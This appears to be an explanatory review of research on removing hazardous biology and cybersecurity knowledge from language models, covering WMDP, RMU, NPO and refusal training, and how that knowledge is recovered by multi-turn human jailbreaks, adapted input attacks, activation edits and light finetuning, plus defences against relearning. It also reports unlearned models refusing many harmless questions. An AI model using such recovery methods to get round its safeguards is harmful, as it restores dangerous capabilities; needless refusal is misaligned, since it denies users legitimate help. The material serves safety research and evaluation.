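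Researchers can test on a small scale how closely a model that has unlearned something matches one that never learned it. A test called TOFU uses biographies of 200 invented authors, which cannot have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Researchers finetune one model on all the biographies and another on only some of them. They then make the first model unlearn the biographies that the second was not trained on, and compare the two.

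For hazardous biology, the same check would require finding every relevant passage in the pretraining data and training a large model again without them. Most researchers instead use a test score, usually from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues released with their own unlearning method. The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

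Experts wrote the questions to cover precursors and components of dangerous knowledge, and removed any that were too sensitive to publish. The researchers kept 122 sensitive biology questions private to check whether the public questions were a good proxy for them. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

Successful removal should leave a WMDP score somewhat above 25%, because some of the questions are harmless and a model that had lost only dangerous knowledge would still answer them. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions did not test dangerous knowledge. One asked which command changes a file's permissions. The paper estimates that perfect unlearning would lower one model's score from 58% to about 30%.

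A model can also score low because its knowledge is hidden rather than removed. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) point to a method that does better on WMDP than other unlearning methods without changing the model's parameters. A separate detector spots hazardous questions and scrambles them before they reach the model, much as a safety classifier would block them. Łucki and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard, under which unlearning fails if anyone can recover a significant part of the original accuracy without changing the model's parameters, or by training it on data that has little or nothing to do with the unlearned knowledge.

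### NPO and refusal training

Ordinary training raises the probability that the model gives to each text in its data. The simplest way to unlearn, *gradient ascent*, reverses this for texts in the forget set. It has no natural stopping point, because its objective is the logarithm of the probability, and halving a probability of one in a million counts for as much as halving a probability of 50%. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained this way soon collapses and writes gibberish.

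Their alternative, *negative preference optimisation* (NPO), rewards further cuts less and less. The version that Łucki and colleagues tested minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\!\left[\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\!\beta}\right)\right]\;-\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_R}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here *D*<sub>F</sub> is the forget set, *D*<sub>R</sub> is the retain set, *π*<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training and *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the original model. The first term falls as the model becomes less likely to give the unwanted answers. The second term preserves its performance on the retain set, and *α* sets that term's weight.

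With *β* = 1, the first term starts at about 1.39 for each example. It falls to 0.02 once the model is a hundred times less likely to give the answer than it was at the start. Since the term can't go below 0, more training on that example can barely reduce it any further. A smaller *β* weakens this limiting effect, and as *β* approaches zero the method becomes gradient ascent.

When the task on TOFU was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO with a retain term passed a statistical test of similarity to the retrained model while keeping the model largely useful. On hazardous biology, a much broader subject, Łucki and colleagues found that NPO without the retain term ruined their models' general abilities.

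For comparison they also trained a model to refuse, using *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). This is a form of preference training that learns directly from pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. It minimises

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

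where *y*<sub>w</sub> is the preferred answer, *y*<sub>l</sub> is the rejected one and *σ*(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>). For hazardous questions, the preferred answer was a refusal and the rejected one was the correct answer. For harmless questions it was the other way round.

Leaving the preferred answer out of the DPO formula gives the first term of NPO, apart from a factor of two. DPO trains the model to replace a correct answer with a refusal, while NPO only makes the correct answer less likely.

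### How RMU scrambles activations

Li, Pan and colleagues took a different approach in *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), which changes the model's activations and ignores its answers. RMU minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\!\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|M_\theta(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\big\|^2\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_R}\!\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|M_\theta(t)-M_{\mathrm{ref}}(t)\big\|^2\right]$$

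*M*<sub>θ</sub>(*t*) is the list of activations that the model being trained computes for token *t* at one fairly early layer, and *M*<sub>ref</sub>(*t*) is the original model's list. *L*<sub>x</sub> is the number of tokens in text *x*. The vector **u** is a random direction, chosen once and then fixed, and *c* sets its strength.

The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards this meaningless target, so later layers receive no useful input. The second keeps the activations for other text at their original values. As a result, the model writes nonsense about hazardous subjects and behaves normally otherwise. Zou and colleagues' circuit breakers work on a similar principle.

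The table shows accuracy before and after RMU. General knowledge is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr. The best of them left biology at 43.8% and cut general knowledge to 51.2%.

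RMU lowers average performance only slightly, but the unlearned model did much worse on MMLU's questions about the neighbouring subjects of virology and computer security, including introductory material. Li, Pan and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

They also looked for signs that the knowledge was still there. Linear probes of the model's activations did barely better than guessing at any layer, and they concluded from this that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". An automated search for jailbreak text jailbroke the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps on each of two questions, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps.

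Two questions and one kind of attack are weak evidence for that claim. The probes are better evidence, but they show only that the answers are missing from the activations. The knowledge could still be in the parameters of later layers, which cannot use it while they receive noise from the earlier layers.

### What people recovered by talking to the model

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced red-teamers to attack several defences through an ordinary chat window. The red-teamers could send many messages in a conversation, as real users do, whereas most published tests had used automated attacks that send only one. Nathaniel Li was first author of both this study and the WMDP paper, so one of RMU's inventors was also among its critics here.

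The study first tested four defences against harmful requests in general, all on versions of Llama-3-8B. For each request, up to three people in turn had 30 minutes each to jailbreak the model. The table gives the attack success rate, here the share of 240 HarmBench requests that got a harmful answer.

| Defence | Human red-teamers | Best single automated attack | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
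| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DeRTa (trains the model to refuse partway through an answer) | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet (a closed model with circuit breakers) | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for Cygnet come from its developers' tests, which may have used different settings. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, and about 92% needed more than one turn. After removing sensitive material, the researchers published 537 of the jailbreaks, containing 2,912 prompts.

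Human red-teamers beat the automated attacks by a wide margin on every defence. Two defences with single-digit or zero failure rates under automated attack failed on more than 70% of requests under human attack. The study does not separate the effect of human skill from the effect of using several turns, and the red-teamers could also vary how random the model's answers were. Li, Han and colleagues warn against treating the comparison as one-to-one. For a developer, it hardly matters which of these advantages caused the difference, since a real attacker has all of them.

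Li, Han and colleagues then applied RMU to Llama-3-8B and rewrote 43 multiple-choice WMDP biology questions as open-ended ones, so that nobody could succeed by guessing a letter. Human red-teamers got correct answers to 22 of them (51.2%). According to the paper's figures for each attack, the best automated attack succeeded on 11.6% and all six together on 25.6%. With only 43 questions, the human rate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

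Nobody changed the model's parameters in this experiment, so the recovered answers must already have been in the model unless the red-teamers supplied them in conversation. That seems unlikely for most of the answers, because the red-teamers had no technical experience in biosecurity. The results do not include how many of the 43 questions the original model could answer, so 51.2% is not necessarily the share of lost knowledge that came back.

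Unlearning did make the red-teamers' work harder. They found that some usually reliable tactics, such as wrapping a request in fiction, did poorly against RMU. They spent 240 hours in total, or almost 11 hours for each question they recovered, though a successful attempt took only about 20 minutes on average. Biologists might have been quicker. One red-teamer also noticed that the model tended to refuse harmless requests.

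### How much of the score came back

Łucki and colleagues asked whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it, as refusal training does. They took the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B and trained their own NPO and DPO versions of Zephyr-7B. They measured a score of 64.4% on WMDP biology for the original model and 29.9% for the RMU version. They counted whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability as its answer, in order to detect knowledge that the model would not output.

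They then tried several kinds of recovery. One is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, in which the input changes and the model does not. Others interfere with the activations, disable a small fraction of the parameters or train the model a little further. To compare methods that start from slightly different scores, it helps to work out how much of the lost accuracy came back:

$$\text{recovered share}=\frac{\text{recovered accuracy}-\text{unlearned accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy}-\text{unlearned accuracy}}$$

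Altered inputs raised the RMU model's accuracy to 53.9%, so the recovered share is (53.9 − 29.9)/(64.4 − 29.9) = 24.0/34.5, or about 70%. Training on ten unrelated examples raised accuracy to 61.6%, a recovered share of 31.7/34.5, or about 92%. The table shows the accuracy after each test, with the recovered share in brackets.

| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt at recovery | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
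| Reading answers from internal layers | 31.8% (6%) | 38.6% (26%) | 48.2% (56%) |
| Altered inputs only | 53.9% (70%) | 46.0% (47%) | 49.0% (58%) |
| Disabling a few parameters | 54.0% (70%) | 40.4% (31%) | 50.4% (62%) |
| Removing directions from activations | 64.7% (101%) | 45.1% (45%) | 50.7% (62%) |
| Training on five hazardous examples | 62.4% (94%) | 47.4% (51%) | 57.3% (81%) |
| Training on ten unrelated examples | 61.6% (92%) | 52.7% (66%) | 57.0% (80%) |

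The result for altered inputs contradicts the earlier finding that an automated search could not break RMU. Łucki and colleagues explain that the standard version of that search works poorly against the kind of noise RMU adds. It succeeded once they adapted it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues later broke a dozen other defences by similarly adapting their attacks.

Removing directions works on the same principle as removing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in ordinary chat models. RMU depends on such directions even more heavily than refusal training does. Cancelling them in only the few layers that RMU had edited restored the whole score, so the knowledge must have survived in the rest of the network. For this test, the researchers compared the unlearned model with the original, which an attacker may not have. Using only the unlearned model, they still reached 54.6%,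 recovering 72% of the lost score.

The pattern in cybersecurity was similar but less clear, because RMU had lowered the score only from 42.6% to 27.7%. Altered inputs raised it to 35.3%, recovering about half of the loss, and training on five hazardous examples raised it to 41.7%, recovering 94%.

### Why ten unrelated examples matter

If someone retrains an unlearned model on virology papers and it can then answer virology questions, the papers may have taught it the subject again. Any model can learn this way, even one that never had the knowledge, so the correct answers are weak evidence about whether unlearning worked. How quickly the model relearns may be more informative.

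Łucki and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing the ten examples from the retain set, which by definition does not overlap with the hazardous material. After this training, the RMU model's accuracy on the 1,273 biology questions rose by about 32 percentage points, or roughly 400 more correct answers. Ten examples on other subjects cannot contain the answers to 400 questions about dangerous biology, so the model must have had nearly all of that knowledge already, and the training must have undone whatever kept the model from using it.

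For the NPO and DPO models, the unrelated examples were multiple-choice questions, so some of the gain may have come from practice in picking an option instead of refusing. But practice with the format teaches no facts, and a model that lacked them would still score about 25%.

The subject of the examples also made little difference. Ten unrelated examples restored almost as much knowledge as five hazardous ones in the RMU model, and slightly more in the NPO model. With 1,000 unrelated examples, all three models returned to their original level. Qi and colleagues had similarly found that training on harmless instructions weakened refusals.

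This kind of test can be misleading when unlearning has broken the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) covers many unlearned versions of four models and compares how much each recovered after the same retraining. Versions that unlearning had barely changed recovered almost nothing, because they had lost almost nothing. Three versions of Llama-3.1-8B that unlearning had wrecked also recovered at most about one percentage point. A low recovered share might therefore mean that the knowledge was deeply removed or that the model no longer works. In another case, retraining restored some of a collapsed model's general ability but not the unlearned knowledge.

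Neither problem explains Łucki and colleagues' main result. The RMU model had lost more than half of its original biology score but only one point of general knowledge, so unlearning had changed it without breaking it. General repair is also too small to explain the recovery in the other two models. Training on five hazardous examples raised their MMLU scores by at most 1.5 points, but raised their WMDP biology scores by 18 and 29 points.

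### Where unlearning beat refusal training

Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods, like safety training, mostly obscure knowledge rather than remove it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls their study the most comprehensive adversarial evaluation of these methods and repeats the conclusion. The numbers support the claim that the methods mostly fail to remove knowledge, but some of the three methods fail more than others.

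RMU did best when the researchers tried to read answers from the model's internal layers. In the original model, the correct answer becomes readable from layer 19 of 32. In the RMU model, accuracy stays close to chance at every layer, which agrees with Li, Pan and colleagues' probes. The refusal-trained model evidently still works out many answers internally and then declines to give them. On every other test, though, more knowledge came back from RMU than from refusal training. Someone who examined only activations would have ranked RMU first among the three methods, although it was the weakest overall.

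NPO resisted knowledge recovery better than refusal training on all six tests. Łucki and colleagues see signs of "deep unlearning" in NPO, and suggest that lowering the probability of the knowledge may be a better way to remove it than adding noise. Some of NPO's advantage may come from damage to the model. Its general knowledge score was 52.1%, five points below RMU's, and removing directions lowered it further to 45.6%. A model this damaged may do badly on biology questions even if it has the knowledge. But damage is probably not the whole explanation, because the refusal-trained model scored 49.7% on general knowledge, below NPO's 52.1%, and still recovered more of its biology knowledge.

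### Who could use these weaknesses?

Most of the recovery tests need white-box access. RMU's inventors designed it for a hosted model whose users can only send text, so they cannot disable parameters or edit activations. Even the altered inputs came from a search that used the model's internals. An attacker might find a working input on an open copy and try it on a hosted model, but Łucki and colleagues did not test whether this works.

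*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) suggests that white-box access makes a large difference. In one unlearned version of Llama-3-8B, a white-box search for altered inputs raised accuracy on hazardous biology from 27.4% to 62.5%. Accuracy was 24.7% under two black-box attacks, one of them spread over several turns. Most other combinations showed the same pattern. One exception was Zephyr with RMU, where a black-box attack did slightly better than the white-box one in cybersecurity, though accuracy stayed near 31% under both.

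These results come from automated attacks, whereas Li, Han and colleagues' red-teamers got half of their biology questions answered using only a chat window. The comparison is loose because the red-teamers attacked a model unlearned with RMU, while the Llama-3-8B model in the automated tests was unlearned with a different method. Still, a developer who tested an unlearned model only with automated black-box attacks could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone.

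Customers who can finetune a hosted model have another way to recover unlearned knowledge, because training on ten harmless examples can undo unlearning, and screening the data for hazardous material would not prevent this. Li, Pan and colleagues' proposal accounts for this by having the company apply unlearning after the customer's training and before the model goes into service. The company would then have to repeat unlearning for every customer's model and check each time that it had not damaged what the customer paid for.

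WMDP accuracy is also a rough measure of danger. Picking the right option out of four is much easier than explaining a procedure, and someone who can answer every question may still be unable to carry out an attack. Łucki and colleagues found that the inputs that recovered the highest scores did not always restore the model's ability to hold a conversation. When other inputs restored it, the answers were often wrong and overconfident. A recovered share of 70% therefore does not mean an attacker gets 70% of the original model's usefulness. The open questions in the human study are closer to real use, and the unlearned model gave correct free-text answers in that study.

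All of this evidence about recovery comes from small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and most of it concerns unlearning methods from 2024. Larger models might store knowledge differently, and researchers have since developed stronger ways to remove it. Still, one small model is enough to disprove the general claim that knowledge is gone if tests can't find it. After RMU, a 7-billion-parameter model scored close to chance, passed the RMU inventors' probes and resisted their jailbreak attempt, but it still had nearly all of the knowledge. Anyone who downloads such a model has the access needed to recover that knowledge, and can do so without any hazardous documents.

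## Can dangerous knowledge be removed for good?

A low test score does not show that a model has lost the knowledge being tested. In Łucki and colleagues' experiments, finetuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the knowledge that RMU had apparently removed. To claim that knowledge is gone, a developer needs a definition of "gone" and a test that would detect any that remains.

### Hidden or deleted?

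Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by what the model's parameters reveal. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 (the right answer) or 1949. Imagine training a model in two worlds, one for each answer, and then unlearning the fact in both. If the fact is truly gone, nobody can tell from the finished parameters which world a model came from. In symbols,

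$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0$$

Here *Y* is the right answer, *θ* stands for the trained model's parameters, and *U*(*θ*) stands for the parameters after unlearning. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a large language model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with an experiment. They choose facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the dates of unrelated events, and make a model unlearn all of them. They then retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. Retraining cannot teach the remaining facts, so if the model can then answer questions about them, the answers must still have been in its parameters. Using independent facts also lets the researchers retrain on 628 facts, a much heavier attack than ten examples, without giving away the test answers.

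They ran this test mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions and a version of WMDP with fewer overlapping questions. They tried RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. They measured

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

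Both accuracies were measured only on the facts left out of retraining. For everything the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88%, as long as unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

The 88% recovery rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions, 88% recovery means a score of about 53%. A model that had forgotten everything would still score 25% by guessing, which would count as 42% recovery. Counting only accuracy above guessing, about 79% came back in this example, which is still most of the knowledge.

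Deeb and Roger also checked that retraining does not teach the missing facts. They retrained a model on some of the random birthdays they had assigned to made-up people, none of which it had seen before, and it scored at most 31.2% on the rest. When they finetuned a model on the birthdays and then made it unlearn them, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. Facts learned in finetuning may be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. If so, tests such as TOFU, which rely on finetuned facts, make unlearning look more effective than it would be on real hazardous knowledge.

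A low recovery rate would be weaker evidence than a high one, because if the facts were hidden in different places in the model, retraining on some might not uncover the others. The method also cannot test for skills such as programming, because training on some problems improves performance on the rest.

### What tampering predicts about jailbreaks

Users of a hosted chatbot cannot retrain it because they lack access to its parameters. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether the results of retraining still predict what those users could achieve with text alone. They tested 65 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B, made with eight methods, against five attacks that changed only the input and six that altered the model's activations or parameters.

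The table shows accuracy on WMDP biology for the best version from each of four methods. The last column gives a conversation quality score from 0 to 1.

| Method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
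| TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Every method that left the model useful lost more than 30 percentage points of its apparent forgetting within 16 steps of finetuning. A single step restored over 25 points for six of the eight methods. The strongest finetuning used biology papers, so it could have taught the model something, but 128 or fewer examples are unlikely to explain such large gains on a broad test.

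On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two finetuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a private input attack that the models' defenders had not seen, and finetuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Finetuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what an unknown jailbreak might recover. If a model still lacks the knowledge after finetuning, a prompt probably won't bring it back.

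The estimate can be much too cautious, though. The model with circuit breakers scored 28% under the best input attack and 66% after tampering. Someone limited to sending text might never get close to 66%. But the input attacks on these models used single messages, and human red-teamers have recovered unlearned answers through conversation, so a text-only attacker could probably push the score above 28%.

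Milder tampering, such as finetuning on unrelated text or disabling some parameters, better predicted which models would be vulnerable to input attacks. Che and colleagues also found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked. This suggests that developers can learn a lot by trying a few different kinds of attack, at least on models built on Llama-3-8B.

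### Training against simulated relearning

If a little finetuning restores the knowledge, a developer can include that finetuning in the unlearning process. The developer simulates an attacker, sees what comes back and adjusts the model so that less comes back next time. The general objective is a *min-max* problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\Big[\max_{A\in\mathcal{A}}K\big(A(\theta)\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\Big]$$

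*A* is an attack that changes the parameters *θ*, and 𝒜 is the set of attacks considered during training. *K* measures how much hazardous knowledge the model shows after the attack. The inner step searches for the attack that recovers the most, and the outer step changes the model so that even this attack recovers little. The last term keeps the model useful, and *λ* sets the weight of that term.

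One version, *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), lets 𝒜 contain every small change to the parameters. It resembles latent adversarial training, but the simulated attacker changes the parameters instead of the activations. TAR is built to withstand finetuning itself, and only one of nine finetuning attacks in Che and colleagues' tests raised the TAR models' biology score by more than 10 points. But these models could barely hold a conversation, so their resistance is of little use.

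Like any training, this protects most reliably against what it covers. Deeb and Roger note that TAR fails against a form of finetuning that saves compute by training only a small number of parameters. They also attacked RepNoise, a method that adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text to make finetuning harder. After a wide search for good training settings, their retrained model did as well as one that had never been protected, and an attacker who has downloaded a model can run the same search.

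### Changes that are slower to reverse

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, propose an explanation for why relearning is so quick. A model's activations vary widely along a few directions, the *dominant components*, and only slightly along thousands of others, the *minor components*. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the dominant components. Those components reflect patterns that many texts share, so retraining on related text soon restores them, often by more than 90%.

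Under simplifying assumptions, the share of the change along direction *k* that retraining reverses is

$$R_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where *σ*<sub>k</sub><sup>2</sup> is how much the activations vary along that direction, *T* is the number of training steps and *c* is a constant. By the time an attacker has reversed 95% of the change along a dominant direction, they have reversed only about 3% along one with a hundredth of the variance. Xiao and colleagues therefore ignore the dominant components when they compute the unlearning objective, so that training has to make its changes in the minor ones.

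They call this *minor component unlearning* (MCU) and tested it with Deeb and Roger's method on Llama-3.1-8B. They also tried *collapse of irrelevant representations* (CIR), an earlier technique that filters common patterns out of each parameter update. Each pair of scores in the table shows accuracy after unlearning and then after retraining.

| Method | Biology (originally 64.0%) | Cybersecurity (originally 57.6%) |
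|---|---|---|
| Basic unlearning | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.3% → 55.8% |
| With MCU | 29.1% → 57.5% | 26.0% → 52.0% |
| With CIR | 22.1% → 29.7% | 20.2% → 37.2% |
| With CIR and MCU | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 31.6% |
| With CIR and SAM | 25.9% → 31.4% | 26.2% → 28.5% |

With CIR and MCU together, biology accuracy stayed close to guessing after retraining, and the general knowledge score fell by less than a point. This is far better than any result Deeb and Roger found. Most of the gain came from CIR. MCU did little by itself, and in cybersecurity SAM was the better addition. MCU added 3.3 points to the gain in biology, but that amounts to about one question, because the final test used only a fifth of the set's 144 questions. Similar gains on some other models and datasets make it more likely that the effect is real.

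Xiao and colleagues also tested an attack that trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations, and biology accuracy reached only 28.0%. They did not test jailbreaks or *quantization*, which stores parameters less precisely to save memory and can bring unlearned knowledge back.

*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds the layers that contribute most to recalling facts and pushes the activations for hazardous text away from their original values. It also removes the part of each update that would most disturb other knowledge. On Qwen3-8B, biology accuracy fell from 74.2% to 28.4% and general knowledge accuracy from 73.0% to 68.9%. RMU did worse on both, leaving biology at 36.5% and general knowledge at 60.0%.

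KUDA held up against quantization, a prompt-based attack and attempts to determine whether a given text was in the training data. The last two tests used books and news articles instead of hazardous knowledge. None of the three involved relearning, which had undone RMU's unlearning despite equally impressive scores. MCU and KUDA have each passed tests that have not been run on the other.

### Copying the model into a fresh network

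Unlearning edits a network that already contains the knowledge, so traces can survive in any part the edit does not change. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a method that adds a second step. After the original model unlearns the material in the usual way, a new network with random starting parameters is trained to imitate its outputs, a process called distillation. The new network learns from those outputs, so knowledge that does not appear in them has no obvious way to transfer.

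The copies relearned the material much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning. This was also true for RMU, although the improvement was smaller on arithmetic, one of the abilities the researchers tried to remove. The result fits the evidence that unlearning hides knowledge, because copying only the visible behaviour would make no difference if the knowledge were already gone.

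Distillation can use ordinary unlabelled text, so the developer doesn't have to sort a whole pretraining collection into safe and dangerous documents. But training a large network from random parameters takes far more computing power than a short round of finetuning. The new network will also learn whatever hazardous knowledge the unlearned model still reveals.

### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

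A developer training a new model can filter dangerous documents out of the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that this gives open-weight models tamper-resistant safeguards. A small amount of finetuning on harmless data should not restore knowledge that a model never had. An attacker would have to teach the model the subject, which requires hazardous documents, enough computing power and some idea of which documents matter.

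Filtering has to happen before training, and Deeb and Roger consider it impractical to filter the data and repeat pretraining just to repair an existing model. Sorting the data is also hard. Suppose a collection has a billion documents and one in 10,000 is dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous ones and discards 1% of the rest would leave 5,000 dangerous documents and throw away about 10 million harmless ones. Many of those harmless documents would probably be about biology or chemistry.

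A filtered model can still use information that someone puts in the prompt. If a user pastes in a paper on a dangerous pathogen, or the model finds one with a search tool, a capable model can explain the paper, combine it with others and answer questions about it. Filtering limits the knowledge stored in the model but leaves its general ability to read and reason. A company that hosts such a model would still need to screen inputs and outputs, and nobody can enforce that screening on an open-weight model.

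Other researchers train the model on the dangerous text but confine what it learns from that text to parameters they can later delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) reports an experiment on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. During pretraining, the researchers directed what the model learned from 20 virology-related words and word fragments into a small reserved part of its first eight layers. After training, they removed that part and then retrained the model on virology text to see what it would relearn.

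After the retraining, the model's loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token) was still 0.182 higher on hazardous biology text and 0.032 higher on general educational text. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability of the correct token was about 17% lower on the hazardous text and 3% lower on the general text. The damage was concentrated on the hazardous text, as intended. But the model may still retain a good deal of virology knowledge, and the loss does not show whether it could help someone carry out a dangerous procedure.

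*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) improves on this with *selective gradient masking*, which controls more strictly which parameters each labelled text can change. In its experiments, unlabelled dangerous text also mostly changed the reserved parameters, probably because they already held related knowledge. If this holds in larger models, the 5,000 documents that the filter missed in the example would do less harm, because much of what the model learned from them would be removed along with the reserved parameters.

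### What unlearning can still do against jailbreaks

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* argues that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting and that none of the methods it reviews achieves this. Deeb and Roger accept that making knowledge hard enough to reach could be sufficient for safety. True forgetting seems necessary for an open-weight model, because anyone can finetune it. For a hosted model that users cannot finetune, hiding the knowledge well could be a useful layer of protection.

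Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) provide the strongest evidence for this in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*. They trained models to unlearn harmful answers to 100 requests, with no jailbreaks in the training data, and tested them on 100 new requests. Their unlearning method combines a form of NPO with some refusal training. The table gives the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B on the new requests, which is the share of answers that a classifier judged unsafe.

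| Attack | No defence | Refusal training only | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 25% | 17% | 0% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0.8% |
| Automatically found attack text | 73% | 68% | 4% |
| Requests reworded by another model | 80% | 69% | 15% |
| Answer already begins harmfully | 87% | 88% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues call this spread to new requests a *ripple effect*. They attribute it to harmful answers staying similar even when jailbreaks make the requests look very different. After refusal training, the model still has to recognise each disguised request, whereas unlearning makes the harmful answer itself less likely. The model's internal representations of harmful answers on different subjects also cluster together, so unlearning some of them affects the others too.

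This is good evidence that the training protects against harmful answers, but poor evidence that it deletes the knowledge behind them. Forgetting how thieves work cannot erase separate facts about explosives, so training that affected both must have changed something they share. Zhang and colleagues found that the model had become less likely to use stock openings such as "Here's a plan" in harmful answers, which looks more like a changed habit than lost knowledge. Deeb and Roger found that retraining a model on some facts exposes the others, which suggests that a shared change of this kind is easy to reverse. Zhang and colleagues' main experiments did not include such retraining.

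The unlearned Llama model also refused 29.6% of harmless questions written to resemble harmful ones, up from 4.0%. Circuit breakers gave similar protection against most of the attacks and raised this rate only to 5.2%. Unlearning worked less well on requests for persuasive articles that promote a harmful claim, because such articles can be written in many ways and don't depend on a particular fact that could be removed.

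Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) observe in *JPU* that jailbreaks can get past unlearning by using parameters it left unchanged. Their training is another min-max problem, but the simulated attacker changes the prompt instead of the parameters. In each round, they collect the jailbreaks that still work, trace which connections in the network those jailbreaks use, and train those connections to produce refusals.

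*Jailbreak Path Unlearning* cut the attack success rate on a varied set of 70,000 jailbreak prompts from 21.2% to 4.4% for Llama-2-7B and from 16.4% to 12.2% for Llama-3-8B. Both models also refused fewer harmless requests. The improvement for Llama-3-8B is modest, though larger than that of the five rival defences. Despite its name, the method teaches the model to refuse. Someone who can finetune the model might well undo this, as later training erodes other refusals.

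### Can dangerous knowledge be separated from useful science?

Even a perfect deletion method would need someone to decide what to delete. The 20 terms in the gradient-routing experiment included "DNA", "cell", "tumor", "antibodies" and "vaccine". A model that had lost everything it learned from those words would be of little use to a doctor. The small change in loss on general educational text does not rule out such damage, because most of that text has nothing to do with medicine.

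Fang and colleagues measured the conflict more directly. In the usual test, the text that the model must remember comes from Wikipedia and is mostly unrelated to the hazardous material. When they replaced it with harmless text on closely related subjects, KUDA's general knowledge score fell from 57.1% to 54.5%, and RMU's fell from 56.9% to 51.9%. They also measured the angle between the parameter changes that help the model forget and those that help it remember. At a right angle, the two do not interfere. For RMU, the angle was mostly between 90° and 120°, so training to forget partly undid training to remember. For KUDA, it stayed near 90°, which suggests that better methods can reduce the conflict.

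Zhang and colleagues found less damage. After unlearning, their two models still gave detailed and useful answers to 97% and 99% of 100 harmless questions on related subjects. But the published example questions are about how a cash machine works, what people legally use a VPN for and how a city supplies water, while a researcher developing a vaccine needs knowledge much closer to the dangerous material.

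A model can also deduce a deleted fact if it retains enough of the surrounding science, so Deeb and Roger limit their definition of removal to facts that are practically impossible to guess. As models get better at reasoning, they will probably be able to reconstruct more from the same textbook knowledge. A developer could respond by deleting more of the surrounding science, but the more it deletes, the less useful the model becomes to honest users.

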